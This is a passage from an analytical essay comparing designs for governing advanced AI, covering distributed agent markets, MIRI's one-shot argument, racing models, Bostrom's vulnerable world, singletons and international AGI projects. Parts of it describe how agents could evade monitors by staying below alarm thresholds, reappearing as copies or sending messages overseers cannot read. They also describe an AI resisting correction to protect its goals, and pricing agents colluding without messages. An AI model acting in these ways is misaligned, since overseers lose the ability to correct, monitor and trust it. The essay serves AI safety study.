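In 2023, after language models had changed the field, Drexler reviewed his report section by section and thought its general picture fitted the facts well, although the technology was unlike anything he had anticipated. Developers were using AI to improve AI, for example by having language models produce training data, but no system was rewriting itself. Learning was separate from use. Models with very broad knowledge were doing narrow tasks, and they could predict fairly well what people would approve of.

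Drexler had been wrong to expect specialised systems for specialised services, since developers could adapt one language model to many roles with little work. He concluded that generality makes specialisation easier, and admitted that this weakened his claim that a general agent would be needlessly complex to build. He also admitted that such agents seemed closer than he had thought. Shah and Ngo had the stronger argument on the technical point. Drexler still saw little value in unified agents and expected the main threat to come from people who misuse AI.

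His recent writing therefore concentrates on how people organise capable models. In the subtitle of a June 2025 post in his newsletter, *AI Prospects*, he claimed that "even being a generalist becomes a specialized role". In *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, published around the end of 2025, he bases his proposal on large human institutions. In it, competing models propose plans, and people choose among them with advice from other models. Specialised systems then carry out tasks with fixed authority and budgets, and monitors report what happened so that people can revise the plan.

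Drexler argues that opposed roles would keep the components from conspiring. Developers optimise a critic to find faults in plans, so it doesn't share a goal with the planner. Experiments with several AI systems are needed to test whether this holds in practice. Drexler also says that systems with many components have become dominant, but he cites a February 2024 article that claims only that such systems increasingly achieve the best results.

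### General intelligence that nobody builds

Drexler mostly describes services that people develop on purpose. Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) are more concerned with a collection of agents that nobody is in charge of. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, they propose the "patchwork AGI hypothesis", that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which is an AGI by itself.

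Their small-scale example is a financial report. One agent divides up the request, asking a second agent to find company filings and market news, a third to extract revenue and income from the filings, and a fourth to write and run code that analyses the trends. It then combines the results into a report that no agent in the group could have produced alone. With enough agents and a way to find and hire them, a network might do the same for nearly any task. People might also belong to the network, doing narrow jobs for agents that set the objectives.

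The economic argument for many services is that the best model is too expensive for most work. Businesses often choose a cheaper model that is good enough, and even if the best models became much cheaper, specialised ones might still cost a little less. Demand would then produce many specialised models, along with software that sends each job to the right one. The speed at which this network grew would depend on the cost of connecting agents. If common communication protocols brought that cost close to zero, the network could become complex faster than anyone could build safeguards for it.

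This is a good argument that specialists will exist, but a weaker one that general intelligence will arise from them. Businesses save money by using specialists for routine jobs, but they have most reason to pay for the best model when a job is unfamiliar and difficult, and those are the jobs that would test for general intelligence. Tomašev and colleagues also mention that agents may coordinate well because they are copies of one model, in which case the whole network would have only one underlying set of skills.

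Recognising a patchwork AGI would be difficult, because there is no single system to test and perhaps no clear moment of arrival. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for networks that routinely solve tasks none of their members can solve alone, across enough fields to count as general. Overseers could track the hardest tasks that groups of agents manage and how often new collaborations bring new abilities. They could also map which agents deal with each other and look for stable, tightly connected clusters, which the paper calls "intelligence cores". Nearly any useful team can do things its members cannot do alone, so this test depends on how many fields are enough, and the paper does not set a number. Tomašev and colleagues accept that overseers may have to follow trends instead of waiting for a threshold. A better coordinating program could also make a patchwork AGI emerge suddenly.

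### Four layers of defence

Tomašev and colleagues want agents to trade with each other inside a controlled market, protected by four layers of defence.

*Market design* sets rules for agents' identities, their transactions with each other and their requests to reach the outside world. Agents work in a sandbox, a separate computing environment with monitored gateways, and people check actions that would have real effects. Fees discourage harm. For example, an agent that adds text to a shared database pays a high fee if the text is 95 per cent redundant, because clutter makes searching worse for everyone, and a low fee if the information is new and verifiable. Before a high-stakes job, an agent deposits a bond, which it loses if an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence. Circuit breakers like those on stock exchanges slow or halt activity when it surges. This layer can miss harms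 that nobody has thought to charge for. It also cannot be sealed, since agents have economic value only if they affect the outside world, and a busy market could produce far more requests for approval than people can check.

*Baseline agent safety* concerns each agent on its own. Before an agent enters the market, and at intervals afterwards, assessors check that it resists hostile inputs, pursues its intended aims, leaves a record they can audit and stops when an authorised person tells it to. Stopping it may mean tracking down all the work it has passed to other agents. Individual tests can miss behaviour that appears only when agents interact. For example, pricing programs can learn to keep prices high together without exchanging messages.

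*Monitoring and oversight* use the market's records as it runs. Software scans them for concentrations of computing power, suspicious patterns of trade and emerging intelligence cores. Testers attack the market to find its weaknesses, investigators reconstruct accidents, and independent human overseers can intervene. Under the proposal, some alarm thresholds would be kept secret and changed, because agents could otherwise learn to stay just below them. Monitors can lose track of an agent that disappears and returns as a copy, or that works through others. The traffic may also be too fast for people to follow without AI, and nobody yet knows how well weaker AI systems can supervise stronger ones near the level of AGI.

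*Regulation* responds to evidence of harm with consequences from outside the market. Courts could hold a group of agents liable as one body, as they do with a corporation. Insurers could charge more for risky agents or refuse to cover them, and governments could tax any group that gathered too much computing power. Regulators may miss harm they can't trace through a long chain of agents, or harm from a market in a country with weaker rules.

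The authors do not expect any one layer to be enough. They rely on the layers failing for largely unrelated reasons, but monitors and investigators both depend on logs from the market, and courts would need the same logs to assign blame. Faulty record-keeping would therefore weaken several defences at once.

### How much of the market is central

Although this plan is meant to govern distributed intelligence, it requires a lot of central design. Somebody has to run a central directory that gives every agent an unforgeable identity linked to a legal owner. Somebody also has to set the fees, certify the agents, choose the secret thresholds and have the power to pause the whole market. The plan also calls for international agreements so that no country becomes a haven for dangerous agents.

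Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their plan needs some central enforcement, and that powerful people or a patchwork AGI itself might capture the central institutions and then disable the safeguards or turn them into weapons. The plan would spread some of the power by having several independent overseers and letting private auditors and insurers compete to check that agents comply.

Many parties would still build the agents, and the authors want to try small markets for narrow uses before larger ones, so the result resembles a stock exchange under a strong regulator rather than a master design. The difficulty is getting everyone to take part. Developers already release agents onto the open internet, and an agent that pays no fees, posts no bond and waits for no approval is cheaper to run. The authors recognise that careful agents could lose business to careless ones inside the market.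 Agents in the market could lose business to those outside it in the same way, so some authority would have to make membership compulsory.

They suggest that a network may nevertheless be easier to govern than a single AGI, because overseers can see and regulate the transactions between its agents but cannot read an AGI's thoughts. This depends on overseers being able to understand the transactions. If Ngo is right that people do not understand the best divisions of labour, agents may cooperate best through messages that are meaningless to an overseer, and making those messages legible would reduce performance.

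### When one model can do more

The patchwork hypothesis rests partly on the claim that no single model has close to all the abilities AGI requires. Tomašev and colleagues point out that models can solve doctoral-level problems and then make embarrassing mistakes on easy ones. They add that most models could not manage software tasks longer than about three hours. Task length here is the time a skilled person would need, and a model's limit, called its time horizon, is the length at which it succeeds half the time.

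The three-hour figure quickly became outdated. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure longer ones. Success at long software tasks does not make a model general, and a model can improve greatly on average while remaining uneven across tasks. But the more one model can do, the less it needs a network to supply the abilities it lacks.

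Cost would still be a reason to use many agents. A business might have one very capable model plan the work and hand the simple parts to cheaper ones. This would be more like a single agent with assistants than a patchwork, and its safety would depend mostly on the planning model, which is close to the coordinating service that worried Ngo. The four layers would still be useful, since they are also meant for markets in which some of the agents are AGIs, but testing the individual agent would matter more than the hypothesis implies.

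Drexler's view holds up better under the shift to general models, because he no longer needs models to be narrow. Developers can give a general model a bounded task, a budget and an independent reviewer, however capable it is. But these limits bind only the developers who choose to impose them, whereas the narrowness of earlier models limited every developer.

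## The case for one master design

Voluntary limits do not bind the developers who worry people most, those who refuse to accept them. Four arguments for central control build on this problem. People often treat them as one argument, but they rest on different premises and support different kinds of unity.

### The first failure may be the last

Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nate Soares and their colleagues at MIRI argue from what a failure would cost:

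1. A superhuman AI with the wrong goals could stop people from correcting it, and would have reason to.
2. Tests on weaker systems cannot reliably show how an AI will behave once it has that power.
3. Therefore, its control design has to be right before anyone runs it.

For the first premise, MIRI points out that an AI pursuing one goal would treat a change to that goal as an obstacle, because the altered system would stop pursuing the original. For the second, MIRI compares testing an AI to judging a candidate for high office by how he uses power in a board game when he knows you are watching. A system too weak to take over has no real opportunity to refrain from doing so, so its good behaviour is poor evidence of how it would act if it could. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* reproduces the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which divides the problem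 into Before and After. Developers have to align an AI before it is able to kill them, and the alignment then has to hold once it is able to.

Yudkowsky's *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026) cites precedents from engineering and war. NASA built the Viking 1 lander so that engineers on Earth could repair its software by radio. In November 1982, an update meant to protect the battery overwrote the program that pointed the antenna. The lander could no longer receive updates, so the engineers could not correct the mistake. The French built the Maginot Line using what they had learned in the First World War. They expected a German force to need at least three days, and probably a week, to cross the forested Ardennes. The Germans crossed faster, and France fell before anyone could apply the lesson.

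The usual reply is that developers will learn a lot from failures that kill nobody. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano expects them to learn much about alignment through experiments and trial and error. Another researcher, Sam Marks, has suggested that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch them. In the discussion of *Irretrievability*, Yudkowsky's defenders answered that everyone accepts that people would learn, and that the question is whether they would learn enough. Analogies can't settle how much people would learn. One commenter also observed that Germany's invasion plan succeeded even though it too had only one try.

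A design can count as "right" without being perfect. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky wrote that he would accept a powerful AGI that carried out one pivotal engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

This argument is about when people design. It requires each superhuman system to have a finished design, whether one project builds such systems or ten do. But each project makes its own first attempt. If every project has a 90 per cent chance of getting it right, and their failures are independent, the chance that none fails is 59 per cent for five projects and 35 per cent for ten. If any single failure is fatal, that is a reason to allow very few attempts.

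The precedents also count against master design. NASA's engineers knew the relevant physics, planned for years and still lost spacecraft. If AI is harder than that and we get only one try, the natural conclusion is not to attempt it, as MIRI recommends. It wants a worldwide halt to work on superintelligence, and it wants governments to prepare an "off switch" by tracking the hardware and confining advanced AI work to a few monitored sites. It thinks the research needed to resume safely could take several generations.

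### One project may end up in charge

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to very advanced AI, has revived the argument from an intelligence explosion. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) reasons roughly as follows:

1. Whoever builds the first AGI decides what it is for and who may change that.
2. A large enough intelligence explosion would make this project far stronger than everyone else before anyone could catch up.
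3. Therefore, its design would in effect govern the world.

Companies already write documents that describe how their models should behave. Someone has to decide what such a document means in unclear cases and when to revise it, and the obvious candidate is the project's board. If AGI led quickly to superintelligence, that board might be able to automate nearly the whole economy, disarm other countries without bloodshed and prevent anyone from building a rival.

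Forethought considers a private company the least likely to get that far, because its own government starts with much more force and could take it over. A government project would have no higher authority to take it over, but other countries could still threaten war or withhold the components needed to make advanced chips to obtain a copy of the model.

This is the strongest form of unity, with one project's AI and one final authority. But it is a forecast, and someone who accepts it may still think the result would be terrible. If a single winner is likely, the forecast gives people a reason to care about the first project's design, but it doesn't give them a reason to create a winner where none is likely. Forethought also lists less dramatic possibilities, including one in which competitors soon catch up.

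The classic case for a master design needs both the argument about an intelligence explosion and the one about final failures. Many designs might matter if there were no intelligence explosion, and the winning project could correct its design later if failures weren't final.

### Careful developers lose races

Another argument requires neither a runaway system nor anyone who wants a catastrophe:

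1. A developer who takes less care is more likely to finish first.
2. Each developer would rather win than let a rival win.
3. So each takes less care than it would without rivals, although all of them would prefer a world in which everyone was careful.
4. Therefore, someone needs the authority to make all of them careful.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple model of this in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1, which is also the probability that its AI causes no disaster. Taking precautions slows a team down, so the team with the highest ability minus s builds the first AI. If that AI causes a disaster, every team gets 0. Otherwise the winner gets 1 and the loser gets 1 − e, where e measures how much the loser minds losing.

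Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety level s. The rival can overtake only by going below s − Δ. Overtaking is then worth just under s − Δ to the rival, while staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. The rival is content to stay behind if

(1 − e)s ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ / e

With a lead of 0.2 and e at 0.5, the leader can choose a safety level no higher than 0.4, which leaves a 60 per cent chance of disaster. If the rival considers losing as bad as a disaster, e is 1 and the limit falls to 0.2. Two evenly matched teams that mind losing at all push each other's safety level down to zero. A team with no rivals would choose a safety level of 1.

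The formula allows remedies other than a monopoly, such as a larger lead or a smaller e. The leader could reduce e by promising to share the gains. With a lead of 0.2, full safety becomes possible once e is 0.2 or less. The model also leaves out customers who avoid unreliable products and courts that punish negligence, both of which give developers selfish reasons to be careful.

This argument supports an enforceable minimum standard of care for every developer, which they could meet with entirely different designs. The authority enforcing it has to cover all the serious competitors, because merging some of them may only move the race elsewhere. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) leaves open how much China would speed up if the United States combined its AI companies into one project.

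### One careless actor may be enough

The demand for coverage without gaps comes from Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) and some grey (moderately harmful or mixed). None has been black, which would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a nuclear weapon had needed only a piece of metal, some glass and a battery, instead of several kilograms of plutonium or enriched uranium.

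1. Some future technology may allow a few people, or a few states, to devastate civilisation.
2. Among billions of people and nearly two hundred states, somebody will use it unless prevented.
3. Therefore, if such a technology arrives, only controls that reach every person and every state will be enough.

His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, nothing reliably solves the worst coordination problems between states, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation means that at least 15 per cent of the world's population dies, or that world output falls by more than half for over a decade.

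Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to that destructive minority. One in a million is about 8,000 people worldwide. If police stopped 99.9 per cent of them, eight would remain, and in the worst cases one is enough to cause devastation. He estimates that persuading half the group to be less destructive would cut the risk by only 5 or 10 per cent, because nobody knows whether devastation would take one such person or thousands. If the number needed is equally likely to fall within any power of ten, a group of 8,000 covers 3.9 powers of ten and halving it removes 0.3 of one, which reduces the risk by about 8 per cent.

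Bostrom thinks it would be enough to combine extremely effective policing inside each country with a global body that could compel every country to take part. He imagines everyone wearing a tag with cameras and microphones, which AI monitors for signs of an attack. He calculated that this would cost about $140 a person each year, less than 1 per cent of world output. Policing citizens would not help if states themselves were the danger, as they might be if a weapon gave an advantage to whoever struck first. He lists AI among the technologies that might produce such a weapon.

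Waiting until the danger is obvious may not work, because building such a system would take years and there might be only hours or days of warning. Bostrom suggests that states could build the capacity beforehand and leave it mostly unused, though he admits that this would make oppression more likely.

He considers the hypothesis an open question and does not say whether the benefits of such powers outweigh the dangers. The unity it requires is institutional and fairly narrow. The global authority would have to prevent great-power war and control the most dangerous technologies, but it could leave other matters alone. AI systems could have any number of designs as long as none was beyond the authority's control.

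### What a singleton could look like

An authority that nobody on Earth could escape would be a singleton in Bostrom's sense, or close to one. A singleton could be a democratic world republic rather than a tyranny. Bostrom also allows for a singleton without a government, if all advanced cultures came to share the same basic values and acted on them.

A machine singleton might be almost undetectable in daily life. It could guarantee security and a few other background conditions and otherwise leave people to do as they liked. Bostrom warns against assuming that it would have the faults of large human bureaucracies, such as rigidity or a tendency to expand their powers, though some singletons might.

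They all share the ability to solve global coordination problems. Bostrom's examples include arms races, the seizure of power by whoever gets a decisive technology first, and evolution towards ways of life that nobody would choose. He also includes a race to colonise space that wastes resources everyone might have shared, which he takes from a model by Hanson.

A singleton could still be bad, since a permanent dictatorship also fits the definition. Supporters of a singleton therefore have to say which kind they want and how people would get it.

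### What the design would have to settle

A master design must specify at least three things. The first is its *goals*, which cover what the AI should pursue and who decides when the instructions are unclear. The second is its *authority over other AI systems*, such as the power to inspect them, shut them down or prevent anyone from building them, because without this authority it is only one design among many. The third is a *rule for amendment*, which sets out who can change the design and how.

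The rules for changing the AI's goals are the hardest part of the design to write. An AI that firmly protects its goals will also protect any mistakes in them, but one that accepts new goals will accept them even from someone who steals or usurps control of it. Three proposals handle this problem in different ways.

| | Goals | Authority over other AI | Amendment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Coherent extrapolated volition** | What humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed | Whatever those wishes support | The AI may replace its first instructions if those wishes favour it |
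| **AI nanny** | Prevent dangerous technology; end disease and scarcity | Worldwide surveillance and a large force of robots | Goals stay fixed, and the AI must hand over control within 200 years |
| **International project** | Targets that member states choose | Members ban advanced training outside the project | Large majorities of votes and founders; a later treaty replaces the first |

Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition in 2004 as a way to avoid writing down a list of human values. The AI would work out what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and act where those wishes agreed. In his example, a man who wants a diamond asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B, so he really wants box B. Under this proposal, the programmers would not impose their own opinions on everyone else. But people could not easily check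 the answer, because an AI that extrapolated badly would also claim to know better than they did. No one knows how far the wishes of eight billion people would agree. By 2022 Yudkowsky considered the idea far too complicated for a first attempt at AGI.

Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI researcher, proposed an "AI nanny" around 2012 as a way to buy time. It would be smarter than people, but not vastly, and would keep the world safe until somebody understood how to create superintelligence. Goertzel wanted it to have strong inhibitions against changing its goals, rapidly increasing its own intelligence, or doing anything that a large majority of people would oppose if they knew about it in advance. It would also listen to thoughtful people who believed it had misread its instructions. But a machine that could police the entire planet would already be dangerous, so its builders would first need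 to solve much of the problem it was supposed to give them time to solve.

### A single project, in several versions

The recent proposals put more weight on institutions and leave people in charge. They differ mainly over who belongs.

Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project under the United States government alone, and takes no position on whether there should be one. If there is, she proposes that Congress create a board of technical experts with the power to block the training of a new model. Staff would have to show that the project was safe before each new stage, and report dangerous abilities immediately. Her precedent for the reporting is an American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time for such news to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than one.

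*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and Western companies. As at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, members would share the cost of equipment that most could not afford alone. The paper calls a joint project with China "neither feasible nor desirable". *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) describes a global version as one way to end a treaty that restricts AI development. The signatories would build advanced AI together, while the restrictions would still apply to everyone else.

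The most detailed plan is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). Its model is Intelsat, the organisation that countries founded in 1964 to build and own a global system of communications satellites. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) argues that Intelsat is a better model than the Manhattan Project or CERN, because people will probably use AGI mostly for commercial purposes.

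The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, and four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more AI companies and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times as large as they would otherwise attempt. Members would stop training advanced models for AI research outside the project. Other countries that also stopped this training would get a share of the equity, cheap access to the models and a promise that nobody would use AI against their sovereignty. Countries that refused would lose AI-related trade. In the racing model, the plan increases the lead and makes losing more acceptable to the losers.

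The United States would have 52 per cent of the votes, enough to decide ordinary matters. Changing the AI's basic goals would require two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders (six of nine). The other members would hold at most 48 per cent of the votes, so they could not change the goals without the United States, which would itself need the support of at least five other founders.

These projects all centralise the designer, but none is a master design in the full sense, because each lets the designer stop, learn and revise. In the terms of the earlier table, they are closer to an aviation regulator than to a machine whose builders settle everything before switching it on. If MIRI is right about the first failure, being able to revise may not be enough. Hastings-Woodhouse shares this worry, and wants the project to continually measure how hard alignment is and be ready to give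 up on AGI.

### No designer knows enough

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners cannot run an economy well, because the facts they need are scattered among millions of people. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises and manufacturers everywhere use less of it, although hardly any of them know about the mine. Much useful knowledge concerns particular places and moments, and the people who have it could not put it into a report for a planner.

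The designer of AI controls would face the same difficulty. A rule that AI may not recommend a drug dose without a doctor's approval protects patients in a city hospital but may kill patients in a village three days from the nearest doctor. Nobody at the centre knows all such cases, and the people who know about particular cases may not realise that anyone is writing a rule.

One reply to Hayek is that a master design can be short. He objected to detailed direction but favoured general laws within which people could use their own knowledge. A design that forbade a few catastrophic acts and left decisions such as doses to local judgement would largely avoid his objection, but it would also give up much of the control that makes a master design attractive.

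A more ambitious reply is that a superintelligent planner could gather information that human planners cannot. This might work for facts that somebody already knows. But Hayek later stressed that people also discover things through competition, and a planner cannot gather the results of experiments that nobody has run. Supporters of extrapolated volition would have the AI predict those results, which assumes that it can predict people very well.

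Knowledge of how to control AI is scattered and uncertain. MIRI doubts that even a well-funded crash programme could recognise a sound alignment method, since its leaders would need expertise to choose the right experts, and many candidates would have strong incentives to oversell their ideas. Hastings-Woodhouse would give each research approach a separate team, because nobody can yet tell which will succeed. That would preserve variety within the project, but one board would still choose among the results, and a researcher it turned down would have no rival laboratory to go to.

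### One error, everywhere

A flaw in a single design affects every place that uses it. Bostrom makes the equivalent point about governments. When one state adopts a ruinous system, its neighbours overtake it, people emigrate, and its reformers can point to countries that do better. A bad singleton, meaning a single authority over the whole world, would have no neighbours to provide these checks. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* he calls this a "single point of failure", and adds that a captured world government might never permit the experiments that would show a better way.

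He suggests that a good singleton could preserve different societies within itself as a precaution. This helps against stale ideas and bad local policies, but much less against an error in the common layer, since all the societies would depend on it.

Defenders of a single design can also use the objection against distributed design. Several independent projects are safer if the sound ones can contain one that fails. If they can't, each additional project adds another chance of disaster, as in the earlier calculation with ten projects.

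It is hard to tell in advance whether a single project would be more or less secure against theft. Such a project would have fewer systems to guard and more money to guard them with. But Forethought notes that fewer systems do not necessarily mean fewer components to protect, and that a central project might provoke bigger and earlier attacks.

### Who holds the controls

One objection to a master design is that, if it works perfectly, it gives somebody perfect control. In a 2024 study, Forethought found it very unclear whether merging the Western AI projects would be good or bad, but tentatively guessed that it would be bad because it would concentrate power. A sole project would have no Western competitor and would be closer to the American government, and the rest of the world would have less access to advanced AI. *AI centralization and the One Ring* describes governing such a project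 as possibly "the highest-stakes constitutional design question in history", and suggests that having several projects would relieve much of the worry.

Private development is not obviously safer on this point. A company's AI would by default answer to its chief executive or its board, and Forethought's 2026 note on world government warns that a chief executive with AGI could outwit the board or ignore it. The note therefore favors several governments, each of which would resist a takeover by another.

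Forethought would limit membership to democracies. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 per cent of people thought rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31 per cent in the countries most likely to join. Forethought also argues that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens is an improvement of eight powers of ten, and that including everyone on Earth would add little more than one further power. Counting in powers of ten makes the exclusion of several billion people look minor, though those people may not see it that way.

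The Intelsat plan adds physical safeguards, since a government about to seize control would ignore a vote. All nine founders would have access to switches that shut down the data centres. The project would also divide the encrypted model among the founders, so that six would have to cooperate to unlock it. These safeguards are better protection than promises, but they might still fail against a country that had half the data centres on its soil and could station troops around them. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* warns that the project could also become powerful compared with any single state that signed the treaty.

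Both sides fear that someone will gain power that nobody else can check. Supporters of a single project expect competition to concentrate power this way unintentionally, while opponents think the project would deliberately concentrate it. Which is more likely depends a good deal on whether an intelligence explosion would leave one winner even without a single project. If it would, there is a strong case for deciding in advance who the winner answers to. But if several developers would otherwise remain about equally capable, merging them would create the unchecked power that both sides fear.

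### Early choices that become permanent

People who write a design before they have much experience will make mistakes, and a sufficiently powerful system may preserve those mistakes. Bostrom thinks a singleton might be stable forever if surveillance and other technology let it prevent every internal challenge.

The main reply is to make the arrangement temporary. Intelsat's founding agreements were interim, and its members replaced them in 1973. Forethought's draft treaty would also be interim, with a permanent settlement replacing it within five years after AGI arrives, or in 2045 if that comes sooner. By then, AGI could help the members design something better.

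Even an interim agreement has to include some terms that are hard to reverse. Forethought would fix each country's share of the votes, because a government could otherwise gain power by creating enormous numbers of digital citizens. It acknowledges that fixed shares could eventually become very disproportionate. The countries with too many votes would then have to agree to give some up.

When Intelsat's members renegotiated, they all still had their own armies and taxes, and a disappointed member could have launched its own satellites. Members of an AI treaty might be in a very different position after an intelligence explosion. An expiry date is useful only if they can enforce it against whoever controls the AI on that day, so how physical control of the AI is divided would matter more than the date in the treaty.

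## A small set of shared rules with free design around it

The middle position fixes only the rules that every AI system must share, as the Internet Protocol does for computer networks, and leaves the rest to many designers. Settling less in advance means that fewer early mistakes can become permanent. The main difficulty is deciding which rules to share.

### How fixed rules make room for variety

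Carliss Baldwin and Kim Clark of Harvard Business School worked out the theory behind this position in their book *Design Rules* (2000). Design rules are early decisions that every later designer takes as given. A lamp maker has to know the voltage and the shape of the socket but nothing about the power station. Their *Modularity in the Design of Complex Engineering Systems* (2006) lists three purposes of dividing a system into modules: to keep complexity manageable, to let people work in parallel, and to allow for an uncertain future. In a later retrospective on *Design Rules*, Baldwin explains that modules give designers the option to postpone a decision, or to try several versions and keep the best.

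The book values these options with mathematics from finance. In a simplified version, suppose a team redesigns a whole system, and the change in the system's value follows a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of σ. Because the team keeps the old version if the new one is worse, its expected gain is about 0.4σ.

Now suppose the system consists of 25 independent modules of equal importance. Each has a standard deviation of σ/5, because the variances of independent parts add up and 25 × (σ/5)² = σ². A team that redesigns all 25 can keep the improvements and discard the failures one by one, so it expects to gain

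25 × 0.4 × σ/5 = 2σ

That is five times as much from the same amount of luck. The gain is larger still if several firms each try their own version of a module. In a thought experiment based on an IBM computer, Baldwin and Clark found that a modular system could be worth 25 or more times as much as a comparable undivided one.

Baldwin now admits that practitioners could never use the formula because nobody knows how to estimate σ. A more serious problem for AI is that the calculation doesn't account for a module that does great harm before anyone notices the fault. In the model, a failed module costs only the money spent on it, and designers can recognise a failure before they adopt it.

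### What IBM fixed and what it left open

The computer in the thought experiment was IBM's System/360. Between 1952 and 1962, IBM had produced seven families of computers that could not run each other's programs, according to History of Information's *Origins of the IBM System/360*. Customers who outgrew one machine had to rewrite all their programs for the next. The Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000) quotes Baldwin and Clark, who called the burden of supporting old programs "a problem of nightmarish proportions".

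An IBM task force met in 1961 and, after six months of argument, recommended replacing the company's existing computer lines with a single compatible family. IBM puts the cost at $5 billion over four years. Fred Brooks, who led the project, later wrote a *Case Study* of the design in which he called replacing the old lines the boldest decision, because competitors were selling machines compatible with the lines IBM was about to abandon.

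Brooks designed the common rules with Gene Amdahl and Gerrit Blaauw. Their 1964 paper, *Architecture of the IBM System/360*, used "architecture" to mean the machine as a programmer sees it, as distinct from its circuits. The rules set the size of a character at eight bits and specified the format of numbers and instructions, the method of addressing memory and a standard connection for devices such as printers. Any valid program had to run on every model that had enough memory and the right equipment.

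Engineers could choose nearly everything else. The smallest of the first six models processed data eight bits at a time and the largest 64, and their speeds differed by a factor of fifty. Device designers had similar freedom. *System/360 and Beyond*, Padegs's 1981 review from inside IBM, reports that engineers at different sites could design equipment separately and expect it to work without adjustment when a customer connected it.

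Other companies used the same freedom without IBM's permission to sell devices that plugged into its computers, and IBM could only sue them afterwards. Courts eventually decided most of the questions in IBM's favour, but by then the newcomers were well established and customers were demanding open connections. Baldwin counts more than 200 new firms in the industry by 1980, four-fifths of which made modules rather than whole systems.

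She also concedes that she based her claim that the modules caused the industry to break up on "a sample of one". She and Lyra Colfer later reviewed 142 cases, and in about two-thirds of them the boundaries between organisations followed the boundaries between modules. The pattern is therefore common, but shared rules do not guarantee that an industry will divide along module boundaries.

### Why the core needs few designers

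In *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975), Brooks argued that a system needs conceptual integrity, meaning that all of it reflects one coherent set of ideas. He thought a system with fewer features that fit together was better than one with many good features that did not. He believed this coherence had to come from one mind or a very few minds that agree, so he proposed that a few architects decide what users see and everyone else decide how to build it.

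Brooks learned this from a mistake on System/360's operating software. His architects wanted ten months to write the specifications with ten people, three months longer than the schedule allowed. Brooks instead accepted another manager's offer to write them on time with 150 programmers who would otherwise have been idle. The work still took ten months, and he estimated that the specifications' incoherence added a year to the debugging. This is one manager's judgement of a single project, but it is consistent with Conway's preference for small design teams.

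Brooks applied his argument only to the part that everyone shares, so it does not support a master design for the rest. It also gives a reason to keep the shared part small, since a few people can understand only so much.

### Which early mistakes IBM could repair

Padegs's review describes errors in IBM's rules and what happened to them. The designers had left out an extra digit that some arithmetic needed for accuracy, and in 1968 IBM corrected this on every machine it had installed. The designers had also provided for a character code that they expected to become a national standard. It never did, no known working program used it, and IBM later dropped it.

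Memory addresses were much harder to change. A 24-bit address can distinguish about 16 million bytes, and the largest early model had one million. But memory became cheaper faster than expected. The registers that held addresses were 32 bits wide, which seemed to leave eight bits for longer addresses. But operating systems and other programs had begun using those bits for other purposes, and much of that software would have had to be rewritten.

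A shared rule is therefore easy to correct while nobody depends on the faulty part. Once others have built on the rule, they may already be using even the parts it left unassigned. Padegs adds that a rule can be too precise. If designers promise a particular result in some unimportant case, a program may rely on it, and the designers then cannot safely withdraw the promise. They do better to declare such results unpredictable from the start.

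### Six rules that AI systems might share

Six candidates for a common core of shared rules appear in some form in the agent markets that Tomašev and colleagues propose. Each could also apply outside such a market.

*Agent identity* links an AI agent to a person or company that is responsible for it. Without this link, a shop that receives a thousand orders cannot tell whether they come from a thousand customers or one fraudster. Agents can create other agents, so the identity has to pass to those too. Websites could start refusing unidentified agents at any time, but the longer they wait, the more businesses will rely on anonymous agents.

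*Logging* lets investigators trace a harmful result back through the agents that contributed to it. Tomašev and colleagues suggest a record that agents can add to but not edit. Each entry contains a code computed from the previous entry, so if someone alters an old entry, it no longer matches the code in the next one. Developers can add logging later, but they can't recover earlier actions that no system recorded.

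*Shutdown* has to reach work an agent has passed on, even to agents at other companies, so each recipient must obey a stop order sent through someone else's system. People also need a safe way to restart, since halting a hospital's ordering system halfway could do harm. Shutdown would be about as hard to add later as IBM's longer addresses, because it depends on how everyone else has built their agents.

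*Liability* rules determine who pays when an agent causes harm. If no one has to pay, victims bear the loss and developers have less reason to take care. Legislatures can change these rules for future harm at any time, but a victim who cannot identify the agent or obtain its records will struggle to win a case under any of them.

*Incident reporting* prevents one company from repeating a failure that another would otherwise have kept quiet. It is the easiest of the six to add, since a government needs little more than an office and the power to demand reports. Tomašev and colleagues would restrict access to the reports, because a description of a weakness also helps attackers.

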